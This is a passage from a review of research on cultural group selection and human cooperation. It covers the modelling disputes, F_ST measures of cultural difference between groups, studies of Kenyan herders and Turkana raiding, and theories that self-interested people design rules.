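Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, did not dispute the algebra but replied that they had never claimed every kind of cultural transmission favours cooperation. Their argument concerned norms that punishment, reputation or conformity can make self-enforcing, in populations where people adjust to the local norm faster than contact between groups mixes the norms. Lehmann and colleagues' main model has neither feature. In that model, helping is costly however common it becomes, and payoffs affect copying so weakly that mixing and chance alone determine how alike group members are.

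To show the effect of speed, Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two norms, each of which gives a higher payoff when most of the group follows it. Half the groups began with each norm, and 2% of the people whom learners observed came from other groups. Relatedness fell to about 0.2 when learners responded weakly to differences in payoff, but settled at about 0.8 when they responded strongly, because nearly every group then stayed close to one norm or the other. The strength of the response matters even more in larger groups. When it is weak, people resemble one another because they happened to learn from the same person, which becomes less likely as the group grows. A strong response makes people alike because the local norm gives them a higher payoff, regardless of group size.

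Boyd and colleagues also showed that fast adaptation has a drawback. When people everywhere respond strongly to payoffs, a beneficial norm that is common in one group stays there, because the few outsiders who copy it soon switch back. Slow adaptation lets the norm spread through all the groups at once, but only if the groups are small. With the values from one of their simulations, their formula gives a limit of roughly 135 people per group.

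The norm therefore needs another way to spread beyond its first group. People may copy only a few neighbouring groups, so that each group sees enough of the successful one to adopt the norm, as in Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model. Groups without the norm may also die out more often. In a simulation with 50 groups of 1,000, a group without cooperators had a 1.5% chance of extinction each year, and a single surviving group resettled its land. The norm spread to most groups within about 500 years. This is an optimistic figure, because the extinction risk amounts to 31% per 25 years, which matches the highest rate that Soltis and colleagues found in New Guinea and is nearly twice the median.

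Boyd and colleagues also used the speed of adaptation to settle a dispute about punishment. Lehmann and three other biologists argued in 2007 that punishment evolves only if people who inherit the tendency to punish also inherit the tendency to cooperate. In Boyd and colleagues' model, people learned the two habits from different, randomly chosen people. When people responded weakly to payoffs, about 30% ended up cooperating and almost nobody punished, as Lehmann's group had predicted. When they responded strongly, about 90% cooperated and 40% punished. Punishers were no more likely than their neighbours to cooperate, but groups with many punishers contained few defectors and so survived more often.

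On conformity, Boyd and colleagues objected that the groups in Lehmann and Feldman's model dissolve every generation, so a group that gets a majority of helpers by luck cannot keep it. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how a group first gets that majority. Boyd and colleagues suggested three ways. Chance may produce one in a small group. A habit may also spread because prestigious people happen to have it. For example, if a change in the weather makes a village depend on its fishermen, and they happen to be cooperative, other villagers may copy their cooperation. Finally, a shared experience may change many minds at once, as defeat in the Second World War seems to have turned Japan from militarism to pacifism. All three are plausible, but none makes cooperation more likely than its opposite.

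### Which assumptions decide the matter

The most important assumption concerns whether a behaviour remains individually disadvantageous once most people follow it. When Lehmann and colleagues reworked Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model with groups of finite size, they found that a norm that benefits its followers once it is common enough could spread even when it starts out rare. They called their results fully consistent with the original ones. Boyd and colleagues acknowledged that an altruistic trait cannot spread in the 2002 model, because selection does not favour it within any group. The two sides therefore agree that copying the successful does not by itself produce altruism. Boyd and colleagues still held that strong conformity could preserve altruism in some groups, but this is doubtful where the sacrifice is large.

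The remaining question, why people in large groups resemble one another, is empirical. If leaders were responsible, a few people would have to teach nearly everybody. Henrich and James Broesch had asked 146 people in a Fijian village of 210 whom they would go to for advice about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. From the answers, Boyd and colleagues estimated a 3% to 5% chance that two villagers had learned from the same person. That is higher than the villagers' average genetic relatedness of 1.8%, but much too low for the leader model. With a relatedness of 0.05 in a large group, the benefit of helping would have to be at least 20 times the cost even if everyone moved, and about 100 times the cost with 10% migration.

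Boyd and colleagues also pointed out that some four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs, and that the border between Romance and Germanic languages still runs roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, despite much migration across it. Newcomers adapting to their neighbours could have kept that border in place, but a chain of influential teachers could not. Language is the easiest case, however, since nobody gains by speaking a language that the neighbours don't understand. The persistence of shared languages is strong evidence for fast adaptation to local norms in general, but only indirect evidence about norms that require people to give something up.

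### One sum, two sets of accounts

Jean-Baptiste André and Olivier Morin argued in 2011 that most of the plausible cultural models explain equilibrium selection rather than altruism, although much of the theory's appeal came from the hope that it would explain altruism.

In *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011) blamed much of the confusion about the topic on biologists and social scientists who had studied cooperation with little contact with one another. They considered it a misconception that group selection is an alternative to inclusive fitness, and regarded the two as different ways of describing the same process.

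The two groups of cooperators and free-riders that served earlier to illustrate the Price equation show what they meant. A group selectionist adds a gain of 0.18 from selection between the groups to a loss of 0.16 from selection within them. An inclusive fitness theorist begins with what cooperators lose by their own acts, which is the cost of 1 times the total variance of 0.25, or −0.25. She then adds what they gain from living among other cooperators, which is the benefit of 3 times the variance between groups of 0.09, or +0.27. Both arrive at 0.02. No experiment could show that one of them is right and the other wrong. (Whether such groups are themselves adapted is a separate question, for which Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen had set much stricter conditions.)

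Inclusive fitness and group selection models can both describe clans replacing other clans. This undermines any claim that human cooperation refutes inclusive fitness theory, but not the historical claim that cultural group selection occurred. The choice of model still has practical consequences. Inclusive fitness models usually assume that selection is weak, so that a single average relatedness can represent the whole population. Boyd and colleagues objected that when groups have different norms and people adapt quickly, a modeller has to track each group separately. In their example, the group-beneficial norm failed to spread even though the calculation based on average relatedness predicted that it would.

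### What counts as success for a cultural trait

In his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader attack. He argued that natural selection explains design because things that copy themselves make random errors, and the versions that leave more copies accumulate over many generations. He thought groups rarely work this way. A successful empire grows larger or richer, but it doesn't produce many small empires that resemble it, and people invent institutions on purpose rather than by random error. In Pinker's view, calling the empire's success "selection" adds nothing to an ordinary history of it. He also expected people to have evolved some resistance to being used for the group's benefit.

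Pinker's objection that groups do not copy themselves is right for empires, but less so for New Guinea clans, which split and found new clans. It also matters less if one counts the people who hold a norm rather than the groups. His objection that people invent things on purpose is stronger. Deliberate invention does not exclude selection, since inventors often misjudge what their inventions will do, but the better they foresee the results, the less there is for selection to explain.

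Two years later Claire El Mouden, together with André, Morin and Daniel Nettle, worked out what one should count. They rewrote the Price equation for culture. A person's cultural fitness is the number of people who learn from her, with each learner divided among all those who influenced him. For any trait,

mean cultural fitness × change in the trait = Cov(cultural fitness, trait) + average of (cultural fitness × change in the trait during learning)

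The covariance is positive if people with the trait have more influence than others. The last term covers any differences between learners and the people they learn from, including those caused by conformity. The helpers disappeared from Lehmann and Feldman's simulation because of this term.

Cultural fitness can differ greatly from genetic fitness. A celibate teacher with a hundred pupils has high cultural fitness but no genetic fitness. Altruism therefore also has two meanings. Darwin's hero, who dies for his tribe and inspires others by his example, is a genetic altruist, but he is not a cultural altruist if he gains more imitators by dying than he would have by living. El Mouden and her co-authors warned that results about one kind of altruism do not carry over to the other. They added that where the two kinds of fitness conflict, natural selection should favour people who resist learning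 traits that reduce their number of children, which is a more exact version of the resistance Pinker described. The tribal social instincts hypothesis avoids this conflict only to the extent that punishment makes obeying a norm increase people's number of children as well as their influence.

### The exchange of 2016

By this time the arguments had become scattered, and fourteen researchers tried to bring them together. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, reviewed the evidence under five questions:

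1. Is culture a system of inheritance that can evolve in a Darwinian way?
2. Do people transmit the norms behind their institutions in this way?
3. Do large groups differ enough for selection between them to work?
4. Do groups compete, and does the outcome depend on their cultural differences?
5. Do humans have adaptations for cooperation that most plausibly arose through cultural group selection?

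They wrote that a single "no" would mean looking for another explanation, and they answered "yes" to all five questions. The first answer has the strongest support. Children copy even the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, whereas chimpanzees tend to copy only the steps that produce the reward. Related peoples also keep similar customs for a very long time. Among speakers of the Tupi languages of South America, several customs changed fewer than five times in ten thousand years. This evidence counts against Pinker's suggestion that culture cannot evolve by descent, and against the idea that people simply improvise their institutions as circumstances demand.

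But four of the answers could be "yes" even if group competition had produced little cooperation. The case therefore depends mostly on the fifth, which drew the sharpest criticism. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton complained that after thirty years the theory could offer only facts that everyone already knew, for example that people have language and religion and punish one another. They compared these traits to Williams's fast herd of deer.

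The Price equation can indicate selection between groups even when belonging to a group has no effect on fitness. Suppose two herds of deer are the same size, one with 80% fast deer and the other with 20%, and that a fast deer has a fitness of 11 and a slow one 10 in either herd. Because the faster herd has the higher average fitness, a biologist applying the equation would attribute 0.09 of the total selection of 0.25 to selection between groups, although no deer gains anything from the speed of the others. A real group effect can be detected by working out how an individual's fitness would change if it moved to the other group. A slow deer's fitness would stay at 10, whereas in the earlier example, the fitness of a free-rider who moved from the less cooperative group to the more cooperative one would rise from 10.6 to 12.4.

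Morin made the same complaint about migration and imitation. He argued that people who move to a better-run society or adopt its rules are pursuing their own interests, so researchers can track the outcomes by group, "but the causality resides entirely in individual choices". He saw little in common between these two processes and the replacement of one group by another, and thought that testing all three as one theory would test only the uncontroversial claim that institutions vary and change.

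In their response, Richerson and colleagues conceded that cultural group selection is a framework for keeping track of variation, and that researchers have to show case by case that a cultural difference decided the outcome. Their example, the Nuer and the Dinka, is not the best choice, because the two peoples differed in many ways. Richerson and colleagues also did not mind if others treated the three processes as separate theories.

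In reply to Morin, they did defend the claim that imitation and migration can spread altruism. Nobody fully understands why an institution works, so people who imitate a thriving society judge by results and may copy its sacrifices along with everything else. If altruists are common there, newcomers will probably learn from them. This is possible, but only while people fail to notice that the society's free-riders do even better. Morin's argument depends on people choosing well and the reply depends on their choosing badly, but neither side had measured how well people choose.

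Other critics, Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham, accepted that institutions matter but argued that self-interested people create them, either by imposing rules or by agreeing on them. When a Cheyenne man borrowed another man's horse without asking, the military chiefs settled the quarrel and then announced that anyone who did it again and tried to keep the horse would be whipped. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey spent ten years working out a system to prevent overfishing. Enga leaders proposed innovations that suited themselves, and the ones that lasted also suited the group. No rival group had to fail for any of these rules to develop. Competition might still determine which rules spread beyond their place of origin, so the two explanations can be combined, but a rule's usefulness is not in itself evidence of group selection.

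Carlos Santana and three fellow philosophers asked what spreads when one culture defeats another. After the Spanish conquest, Mexican communities adopted Catholic saints but turned many of them into local figures, and kept older festivals under Christian names. According to Santana and his co-authors, the conquered peoples resisted, among other things, the wider common identity that had helped Spain win. They proposed listing a sample of traits from the more successful culture, finding out which ones the other culture adopted, and checking whether those were the traits that had made the first culture successful. This test would separate a norm that spread because it helped its group from one that spread with a winning group without helping it win.

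## Measuring cultural differences between groups, 2009–2020

Theory alone cannot settle whether large groups differ enough for selection between them to work. Conformity and punishment keep groups different, but migration and the spread of successful norms make them more alike. Richerson and colleagues therefore treated the size of the differences as an empirical question. Geneticists already had a way to measure differences between groups, and in 2009 three researchers applied it to beliefs and customs.

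### From survey answers to F_ST

The method treats a survey question as a place on the genome and each answer as a variant of the gene found there. Suppose a researcher puts a yes-or-no question to two groups of equal size. If a share *p*₁ of the first group and *p*₂ of the second say yes, and *p̄* is the average of the two, then

F_ST = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/(4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

If 60% say yes in one group and 40% in the other, F_ST is 0.04. With 70% and 30% it is 0.16, and with 90% and 10% it is 0.64. Even an F_ST of 0.2 reflects a large difference, such as when 72% of one group and 28% of the other accept a norm. The same percentage-point gap produces a higher F_ST when a custom is rare. F_ST is about 0.05 for groups at 10% and zero, but about 0.01 for groups at 60% and 50%.

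Researchers usually calculate F_ST for each question and report the average. The average is convenient, but selection acts on particular norms. Two peoples could have a high average because they differ greatly in dress and greetings, yet agree about who must fight.

### Countries and regions

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath made the first large comparison in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009). They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and habits. They measured cultural differences between neighbouring countries, since neighbours are the most likely to compete, and compared these with published genetic figures for the same neighbours. Cultural F_ST averaged about 0.08 and genetic F_ST about 0.005.

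Altruism can spread through competition between these countries only if its benefit times F_ST exceeds its cost. The benefit would have to be more than 200 times the cost if people inherited altruism genetically, a ratio few acts of self-sacrifice reach, but only about 12.5 times the cost if they learned it.

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, turned the method into a scale of cultural distance, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. People in some countries prefer extreme answers, so the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, Britain's 0.046, Japan's 0.115, China's 0.150 and Egypt's 0.234. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States but much further from each other,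 at 0.261. The distances between neighbours matter most for selection, because groups that live far apart, such as Swedes and Colombians, seldom compete.

Culture also varies within countries. The average F_ST between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India, so two Indian regions typically differ far more than the United States and Canada do from each other. If cultural differences determine where selection can act, the groups it acts on in India may be smaller than the whole country.

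Muthukrishna and colleagues note that genes and personal experience, as well as culture, affect survey answers. People in a poor country may worry more about prices because they are poor, and a migrant who became equally poor might soon give the same answer without copying anyone. Such differences raise F_ST, but competition between groups could not spread them. National figures also may not reflect differences between groups in the past, before states had schools and broadcasters that made their people more alike.

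Research on music gives a lower estimate of the differences between groups. Tom Rzeszutek and colleagues compared 421 traditional group songs from 16 peoples in Taiwan and the Philippines and found that nearly all the variation lay within each people's repertoire.

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew compared such estimates with genetic ones. Among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in central Congo, the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002. The table applies the rule to this figure, some of the figures above, and Handley and Mathew's own results from Kenya.

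| Groups compared | What differs | F_ST | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congolese ethnic groups, most different pair | Genes | 0.002 | 500 |
| Neighbouring countries | Genes | 0.005 | 200 |
| Regions of the United States | Survey answers | 0.01 | 100 |
| Kenyan clans or sections, most different pair | Norms | 0.058 | 17 |
| Neighbouring countries | Survey answers | 0.08 | 12.5 |
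| Regions of India | Survey answers | 0.11 | 9 |
| Kenyan ethnic groups, most different pair | Norms | 0.215 | 4.7 |

Even in the last row, selection would favour a herder giving a goat to a stranger only if the gift did the group almost five goats' worth of good. That is a demanding condition, although cultural differences make altruism towards a whole people much easier to select than genetic differences do.

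### When the rule does not apply

The rule assumes that helping has the same cost and benefit however many others help. This is false for any norm that people enforce. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, modeled cases where the assumption fails, and found that the F_ST a norm requires depends on how common the norm already is in the whole population.

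In Mesoudi's example of punishment, each cooperator gives up 0.2 to produce a benefit of 1, and individuals do better by cooperating once half their group does. If only 10% of the whole population cooperates, Beheim and Bell's formula gives a minimum F_ST of 0.23. At 40% the minimum is 0.07, and above 50%, cooperation grows even if all the groups are alike. The simple rule would give 0.2 in every case. That is too low for a norm that few people follow, because the first cooperators have so many defectors to punish, and too high for one that is already widespread.

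Differences between groups are sometimes a hindrance. A whaling crew needs a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail. If one village contained only harpooners and the next only helmsmen, F_ST would be 1, but neither village could form a crew. Differences can also slow the spread of a better convention, because some groups get stuck with the worse one. Beheim and Bell therefore warn against ranking societies by F_ST alone. Selection for a useful norm can be weaker in a population with a high F_ST than in one with a low F_ST, if the norm is rarer in the high-F_ST population.

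### Cooperation among Kenyan herders

The surveys of countries showed that groups differ, but not that the differences are related to cooperation. Handley and Mathew looked for a connection in northern Kenya, where the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd livestock on neighbouring stretches of dry savanna. The four groups compete for pasture and water, and successful raiders take animals and sometimes the grazing land. In one Turkana area, raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men. Handley and Mathew thought this kind of competition was more typical of human history than competition between modern states.

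Their prediction comes from comparing two norms. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who holds the same norm, while the other protects only relatives. People who follow the broader norm lose fewer animals to one another, so their population should grow, or attract newcomers and imitators, relative to the other. Nobody gains by adopting the broader norm alone, because the neighbours would go on stealing. Over time, people should therefore come to cooperate with roughly the same population they learn from, and less with groups whose culture differs more.

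To test this, Handley and Mathew surveyed 759 members of nine clans from the four ethnic groups, asking whether they agreed with each of 49 norms about cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life and customs that mark a person's identity. Almost all of them also heard 16 short stories about a character who meets a stranger, and said whether the character had acted rightly. In 12 stories the character can help, for instance by sharing a well, and in the other four the character can do harm, for instance by stealing animals. Some people heard that the stranger came from the character's own clan, others that he came from another clan of the same people, and others that he belonged to a neighbouring people.

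Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between groups within one people (clans and Turkana territorial sections) and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. Kenya has about a million Turkana and 250,000 Samburu, so norms can differ a good deal between groups far too big for everyone to know one another.

The predicted chance that someone would endorse a cooperative act nearly halved as cultural distance (F_ST) rose from 0.05 to 0.15. The decline was smallest for sharing relief food with a hungry woman and for helping an injured man on his way to hospital. People approved least of trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money.

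Handley and Mathew then recalculated F_ST separately for each kind of norm. Differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, and differences in identity markers had about a third of the effect. The other three kinds had no significant effect. This fits the theory, because raids decide who holds the pasture, but Handley and Mathew say they could not have predicted it.

### Other explanations for the Kenyan pattern

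The 759 people provide less evidence about cultural distance than would be expected from a sample of that size, because the analysis assigned the same F_ST, the average of all six pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who judged a story about another ethnic group. The results therefore depend mostly on comparing one's own clan, other clans of one's own people, and outsiders. They show that these herders think it more important to help their own people than to help outsiders, and that norms differ more between peoples than within them, but not whether a Samburu would rather help a culturally similar people than a more distant one.

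Handley and Mathew asked about only one neighbouring people by name, the Samburu, and in that case the prediction failed. Rendille respondents endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the friendship of the stronger Samburu, and they suggest that elders may have deliberately shaped the norm. This is plausible, but if an alliance can override cultural distance here, alliances and feuds may also explain some of the pattern elsewhere.

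The effects of culture and geographic distance are also hard to separate statistically, because cultural F_ST and the distance between groups correlated at 0.93. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance once they accounted for culture. They add that raiding norms, the best predictor of cooperation, were the norms least closely tied to distance, with a correlation of 0.63. In their view, distance makes cultures diverge, and selection then shapes cooperation to match. The weaker correlation supports this view, but it still rests on a handful of F_ST values. Their evidence against the mismatch hypothesis is also weak. They argued that if people were misapplying instincts from small groups, cooperation should follow familiarity, and therefore distance.

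Cause and effect could also run the other way. Peoples at peace trade, intermarry and learn from each other, which would make them more alike, while war may lead peoples to develop different ideas about raiding.

Handley and Mathew reject the idea that people simply prefer to deal with those who share their rules because it is easier to coordinate with them. They argue that someone who is only coordinating has no reason to cheat a partner who cooperates, whereas the characters in their stories must give something up or pass up a chance to steal. This rules out pure coordination, but it is a weaker argument against the related idea that people help those who live under the same rules because they expect them to return the favour, or to answer to the same elders if they do not.

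Handley and Mathew's best argument is that Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples, even though everyone could gain from a norm against them. Herders know how many men die in these raids, and elders periodically try to negotiate treaties. The norms protect only fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million. If people designed norms for their own benefit, the protection would probably extend further. Competition between cultural groups explains why it stops at the ethnic boundary, but the difficulty of enforcing a treaty on people who recognise different authorities might also explain it.

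The answers were also hypothetical. This matters little for finding out which norms people hold, since the obvious way is to ask them what is right, but it matters more for claims about how they behave. Even games played for real money can be a poor guide to daily life. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier studies in small societies had found little correspondence between anonymous games and real cooperation. It also reports a better match among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, when researchers adapted the game so that people knew who would receive their gifts.

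### One people, many villages

If cooperation depends on an ethnic group's shared norms, villages within that group should cooperate to about the same degree. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace examined this in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011). People in 16 Pahari Korwa villages in central India played a game in which they could contribute money to a common fund. They also took part in a distribution of salt, a valued necessity.

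The villages differed significantly in both contributions of money and decisions about salt. Contributions varied with a person's age and the number of people they would invite to a festival. Decisions about salt varied with the size of the village and the number of adult sisters a person had there. Lamba and Mace concluded that cooperation depends at least partly on local circumstances, and they doubted that stable norms of cooperation existed. They also argued that earlier comparisons had mistaken such circumstances for culture, because most had sampled only one community per society.

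Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, answered that more than half the societies in their first round of experiments, and 11 of 16 in the second, had included several communities. Across the second round's five measures of how people shared money and what offers they would accept, differences between communities within a society accounted for 1.8% to 4.5% of the variation, and differences between societies for 10% to 38%. Lamba and Mace's own figure for differences between villages in the money game was 4%, about what one would expect for villages of a single people.

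Henrich and colleagues make the stronger case about the size of the differences. They also point out that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, and that those that predicted gifts of money did not predict decisions about salt, so some of the associations may be due to chance. Evidence on group size is mixed elsewhere too. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports an experiment in northern Scandinavia that found what the title states, but it also cites a comparison of games across 18 countries in which group size had no significant effect.

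Henrich and colleagues' theoretical reply is less satisfying. They say that norms apply to particular situations and may themselves evolve in response to local ecology, so a correlation between cooperation and local conditions does not count against culture. This is reasonable, but a theory that allows norms either to follow local conditions or to ignore them is hard to test with a single survey of villages. Following people who move would be more informative. If their behaviour depends on culture, it should change to match the new group even when their age, family and wealth stay the same.

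Kristopher Smith and colleagues studied cooperation among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who often move from camp to camp. In four separate years, they had people in 56 camps play a game in which players could contribute to a common fund. Each time, contributions differed between camps but were similar within them, even though camp membership had changed. Individuals' contributions changed from year to year, in line with those of their current campmates. This supports the claim that newcomers adjust to the group. But camp members soon scatter, so one camp has little time to outcompete another, however different the two are.

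### Differences without boundaries

F_ST can be high even when the groups being compared are not real units. Suppose that 90% of households at the top of a long valley follow some custom, and that the share falls evenly to 10% at the bottom. An anthropologist who divides the valley in the middle will find averages of 70% and 30%, which give an F_ST of 0.16, twice the average for neighbouring countries. Yet the households on either side of the line are practically identical. Newcomers do not change their ways when they cross it, and selection has no distinct groups to act on.

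Robert Ross, Simon Greenhill and Quentin Atkinson examined how far culture varies gradually with distance, using 700 versions of a folktale from 31 European peoples. About a tenth of the variation was between peoples. Versions from places farther apart were less similar, as is true of genes, but versions from different ethnic and linguistic groups differed more than distance alone would predict. Institutions may differ more sharply between groups, because a system of courts is harder to borrow than a story, but that has to be measured separately.

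People in a group may not act together even when the group's boundary is sharp. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, a commentary on Bell and colleagues' study, observes that large corporations tend to split into subsidiaries and working groups with their own interests. Other evidence is needed to determine whether groups compete as wholes and whether their differences decide which ones win.

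Since 2020, researchers appear to have used the Kenyan result more often than they have tried to repeat it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites it as evidence that cultural distance reduces cooperation between groups. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* updates Muthukrishna and colleagues' scale with later rounds of the World Values Survey to study why the results of psychological experiments differ between countries. Neither paper retests the link between cultural distance and cooperation.

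Beheim and Bell expect cultural distance to go with hostility among peoples who raid one another, as in northern Kenya. Where neighbours depend on each other for trade, or for help in a bad year, they think it could instead go with norms of generosity towards outsiders. Their model suggests that a new test would be most useful among these interdependent peoples. A survey like Handley and Mathew's, with each neighbour named and assigned its own F_ST, could separate the effect of cultural distance from the effect of having enemies.

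## Who enforces norms and who benefits, 2011–2025

Handley and Mathew (2020) asked Kenyan herders how people ought to treat a stranger. War is a harder test of a norm, because a man who does what his neighbours expect may die. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) examined how the Turkana, who have no central government or police, get men to fight in raids.

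Sarah Mathew did nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, based in a town near the edge of Turkana country. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, local assistants approached nomadic herders who had come to town to sell an animal, water their stock or visit relatives, but not settled townspeople. The sample of 118 men of warrior age described 88 recent raids. Raiding parties could number several hundred men, all of whom ran a substantial risk of death. Most of the men in a party were not relatives or close friends and did not interact day to day.

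Desertion and cowardice were common among the Turkana, who treated them as offences against the community and punished them with beatings and fines. Arizona State University's *Turkana People* explains that men join dangerous raids because they fear punishment, and that the community punishes men who run away because free-riders hurt everyone.

Mathew and Boyd concluded that these norms benefit the Turkana as a whole rather than a smaller group within them. The raiders come from many settlements, so no single camp gets most of the benefit from the risks its men take. A victory also deters enemies and opens pasture for people who stayed at home. The ban on raiding other Turkana, which Handley and Mathew later emphasised, fits this conclusion.

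Interviews can establish that punishment happens, but not how many more men would desert without it. The Turkana also use rewards, and *Intergroup conflict* cites other work by Mathew on how they win over reluctant men by promising them an attractive share of the spoils. Elsewhere, private rewards may be enough without punishment. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that in most small-scale warfare nobody compels men to join, many drop out beforehand, and those who succeed gain status or goods. A few men do much of the killing. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while one man had done so 16 times. A handful of eager men can carry out a small ambush, but a party of several hundred probably has to include many who are not eager.

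### Victims, bystanders and reputation

In the models where punishment can sustain any norm, people punish offences that did them no particular harm. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard doubted that humans have an instinct for such third-party punishment in *Punishment is not a group adaptation* (2011). He argued that people punish to restore fairness, not to support the group's cooperation.

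Reports from several small societies are consistent with his view. The !Kung of southern Africa ignore shirkers more often than they scold them. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, most conflicts are between close kin or regular partners, who generally prefer reconciliation to revenge. People who expect few future dealings with a cheat tend to simply stop dealing with them. Léo Fitouchi and Manvir Singh made a more systematic case in 2023, using records of offences among the Kiowa of the North American plains, the Mentawai of Indonesia and the Nuer. They found that bystanders rarely punished anyone. Outsiders who stepped in mostly tried to settle the quarrel, and offenders compensated their victims to appease them and restore cooperation.

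This explanation suits theft better than desertion. A deserter wrongs hundreds of men, and beating him compensates none of them. But Baumard and Pierre Liénard suspected that self-interest lay behind the Turkana punishments too. A man whose comrade runs away is in greater danger, which makes him more a victim than a bystander. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Reply to Baumard and Liénard*, answered that anyone who appeals to reputation must explain why it produces cooperation on the scale observed. This demand is fair, because a bad name hurts a coward among people who will deal with him again, and most of the men on a raid will not.

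In 2024 Julien Lie-Panis, Fitouchi, Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André published a model in which weak reputation effects could still support large-scale cooperation. They propose that reputation may be too weak to make people cooperate in a difficult task, yet strong enough to make them contribute to an institution that rewards or punishes others for their part in that task.

Some invented numbers show how this could work for a raid. Suppose a man would lose 10 by fighting and 4 from the bad reputation he would get by deserting, so he deserts. Now suppose that each man loses only 2 by helping to punish deserters, and that people notice who stays away. Concern for his reputation is then enough to make him help. If a deserter loses 8 from the punishment, he loses 12 in all by deserting and 10 by fighting, so he fights. With a punishment of 5, he would lose only 9 by deserting, so he would still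 desert.

This argument does not involve competition between groups. It requires that a small contribution be enough to impose a large penalty, and that people can see who contributed. Applying it to the Turkana would require knowing how much a bad reputation harms a man among hundreds of people he barely knows.

### Rules that suit the powerful

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, tried to explain why rules have the content they do. In Boyd and Richerson's models, competition between groups determines that content, and punishing others is an equal burden for everyone. Singh and colleagues assumed instead that people have some idea of how others' behaviour affects them and try to enforce whatever benefits them, through punishment, rewards, reputation or deception. Some people are better placed to do this than others.

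Such people can still produce rules that help the group. Suppose ten herders can steal from one another, and with each theft the thief gains 1 and the victim loses 2. If everyone steals once, the herders lose 1 each on average. Every herder would most like a ban that applies only to the other nine. They may settle for a ban that applies to all ten, unless one of them is strong enough to exempt himself.

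Singh and colleagues found many rules with such exceptions. A study of Madagascar listed 39 rules about authority in the household, most of which governed how a man's wife and children had to treat him. One forbade his children to bring a case against him, whether he was right or wrong. Taboos among the Aranda of Australia reserved the best food for elders, especially old men.

The Kachin of highland Burma provide better evidence because they lived under two systems. In some networks of villages, lineages considered themselves equal. Villagers there owed their headmen no tribute, and compensation for an offence did not depend on rank. In other networks, lineages were ranked and a single chief ruled. Villagers unrelated to the chief had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against high-ranking people required more compensation. This is what Singh and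 colleagues predict, though the tribute could also have made the chief more powerful.

Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection "clearly occurs". In their view, self-interested rule-making can give competing groups different rules, but it can also stifle that competition, for instance if powerful people block a rule that would help the group but hurt them. Inequality does not always harm the group, however. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, describe a model in which those who gain most from a public good benefit from investing more in it, especially when groups compete.

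The Turkana evidence is consistent with both accounts. Mathew and Boyd describe the Turkana as egalitarian, and when people are equals, self-interested enforcement should also produce rules that benefit most of them.

### What the two sides predict

Daniel Smith's review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes three versions of the theory. In the first, people copy their group so uncritically that they acquire genuine altruism. In the second, they punish norm-breakers because punishing is itself a norm, which makes cooperation in each individual's interest. In the third, which makes no assumptions about psychology, competition between groups maintains costly institutions that would probably become simpler without it. Smith considers the first version unlikely, and notes that Boyd himself now presents the theory as an explanation of stable social arrangements, not altruism.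 The table compares the second version with the view that self-interested people design institutions.

| | Norm enforcement and group competition | Self-interested design |
|---|---|---|
| Which norms arise | Any, including harmful ones; competition then favours those that help the group | Mainly norms that benefit the people who make them, and often their group as well |
| Who punishes | Anyone, simply because someone broke a norm | People who gain by it, such as future partners of the offender or officials who keep the fines |
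| When norms change | Seldom from within; mostly through contact or conflict with other groups | When members see a better arrangement or their circumstances change |

Experimenters have tested the predictions about punishment most directly. For *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (2012), Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues designed games in which the two theories predicted different behaviour. In every such test, players behaved as the self-interested theory predicted. According to Smith, they punished selectively, to get more cooperation for themselves later. People do sometimes pay to punish anonymously on a stranger's behalf. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* attributes this to a psychology that evolved in small communities, where someone who mistreats others may well mistreat you next.

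Another experiment bears on the claim that punishment can sustain any norm. If people punish mainly to enforce conformity, they should punish defectors less when most people defect. An earlier study had found this pattern, but its participants had only read how common cooperation was. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants experienced mostly cooperative or mostly uncooperative partners in the game itself, and they punished others for defecting, not for departing from the majority's behavior.

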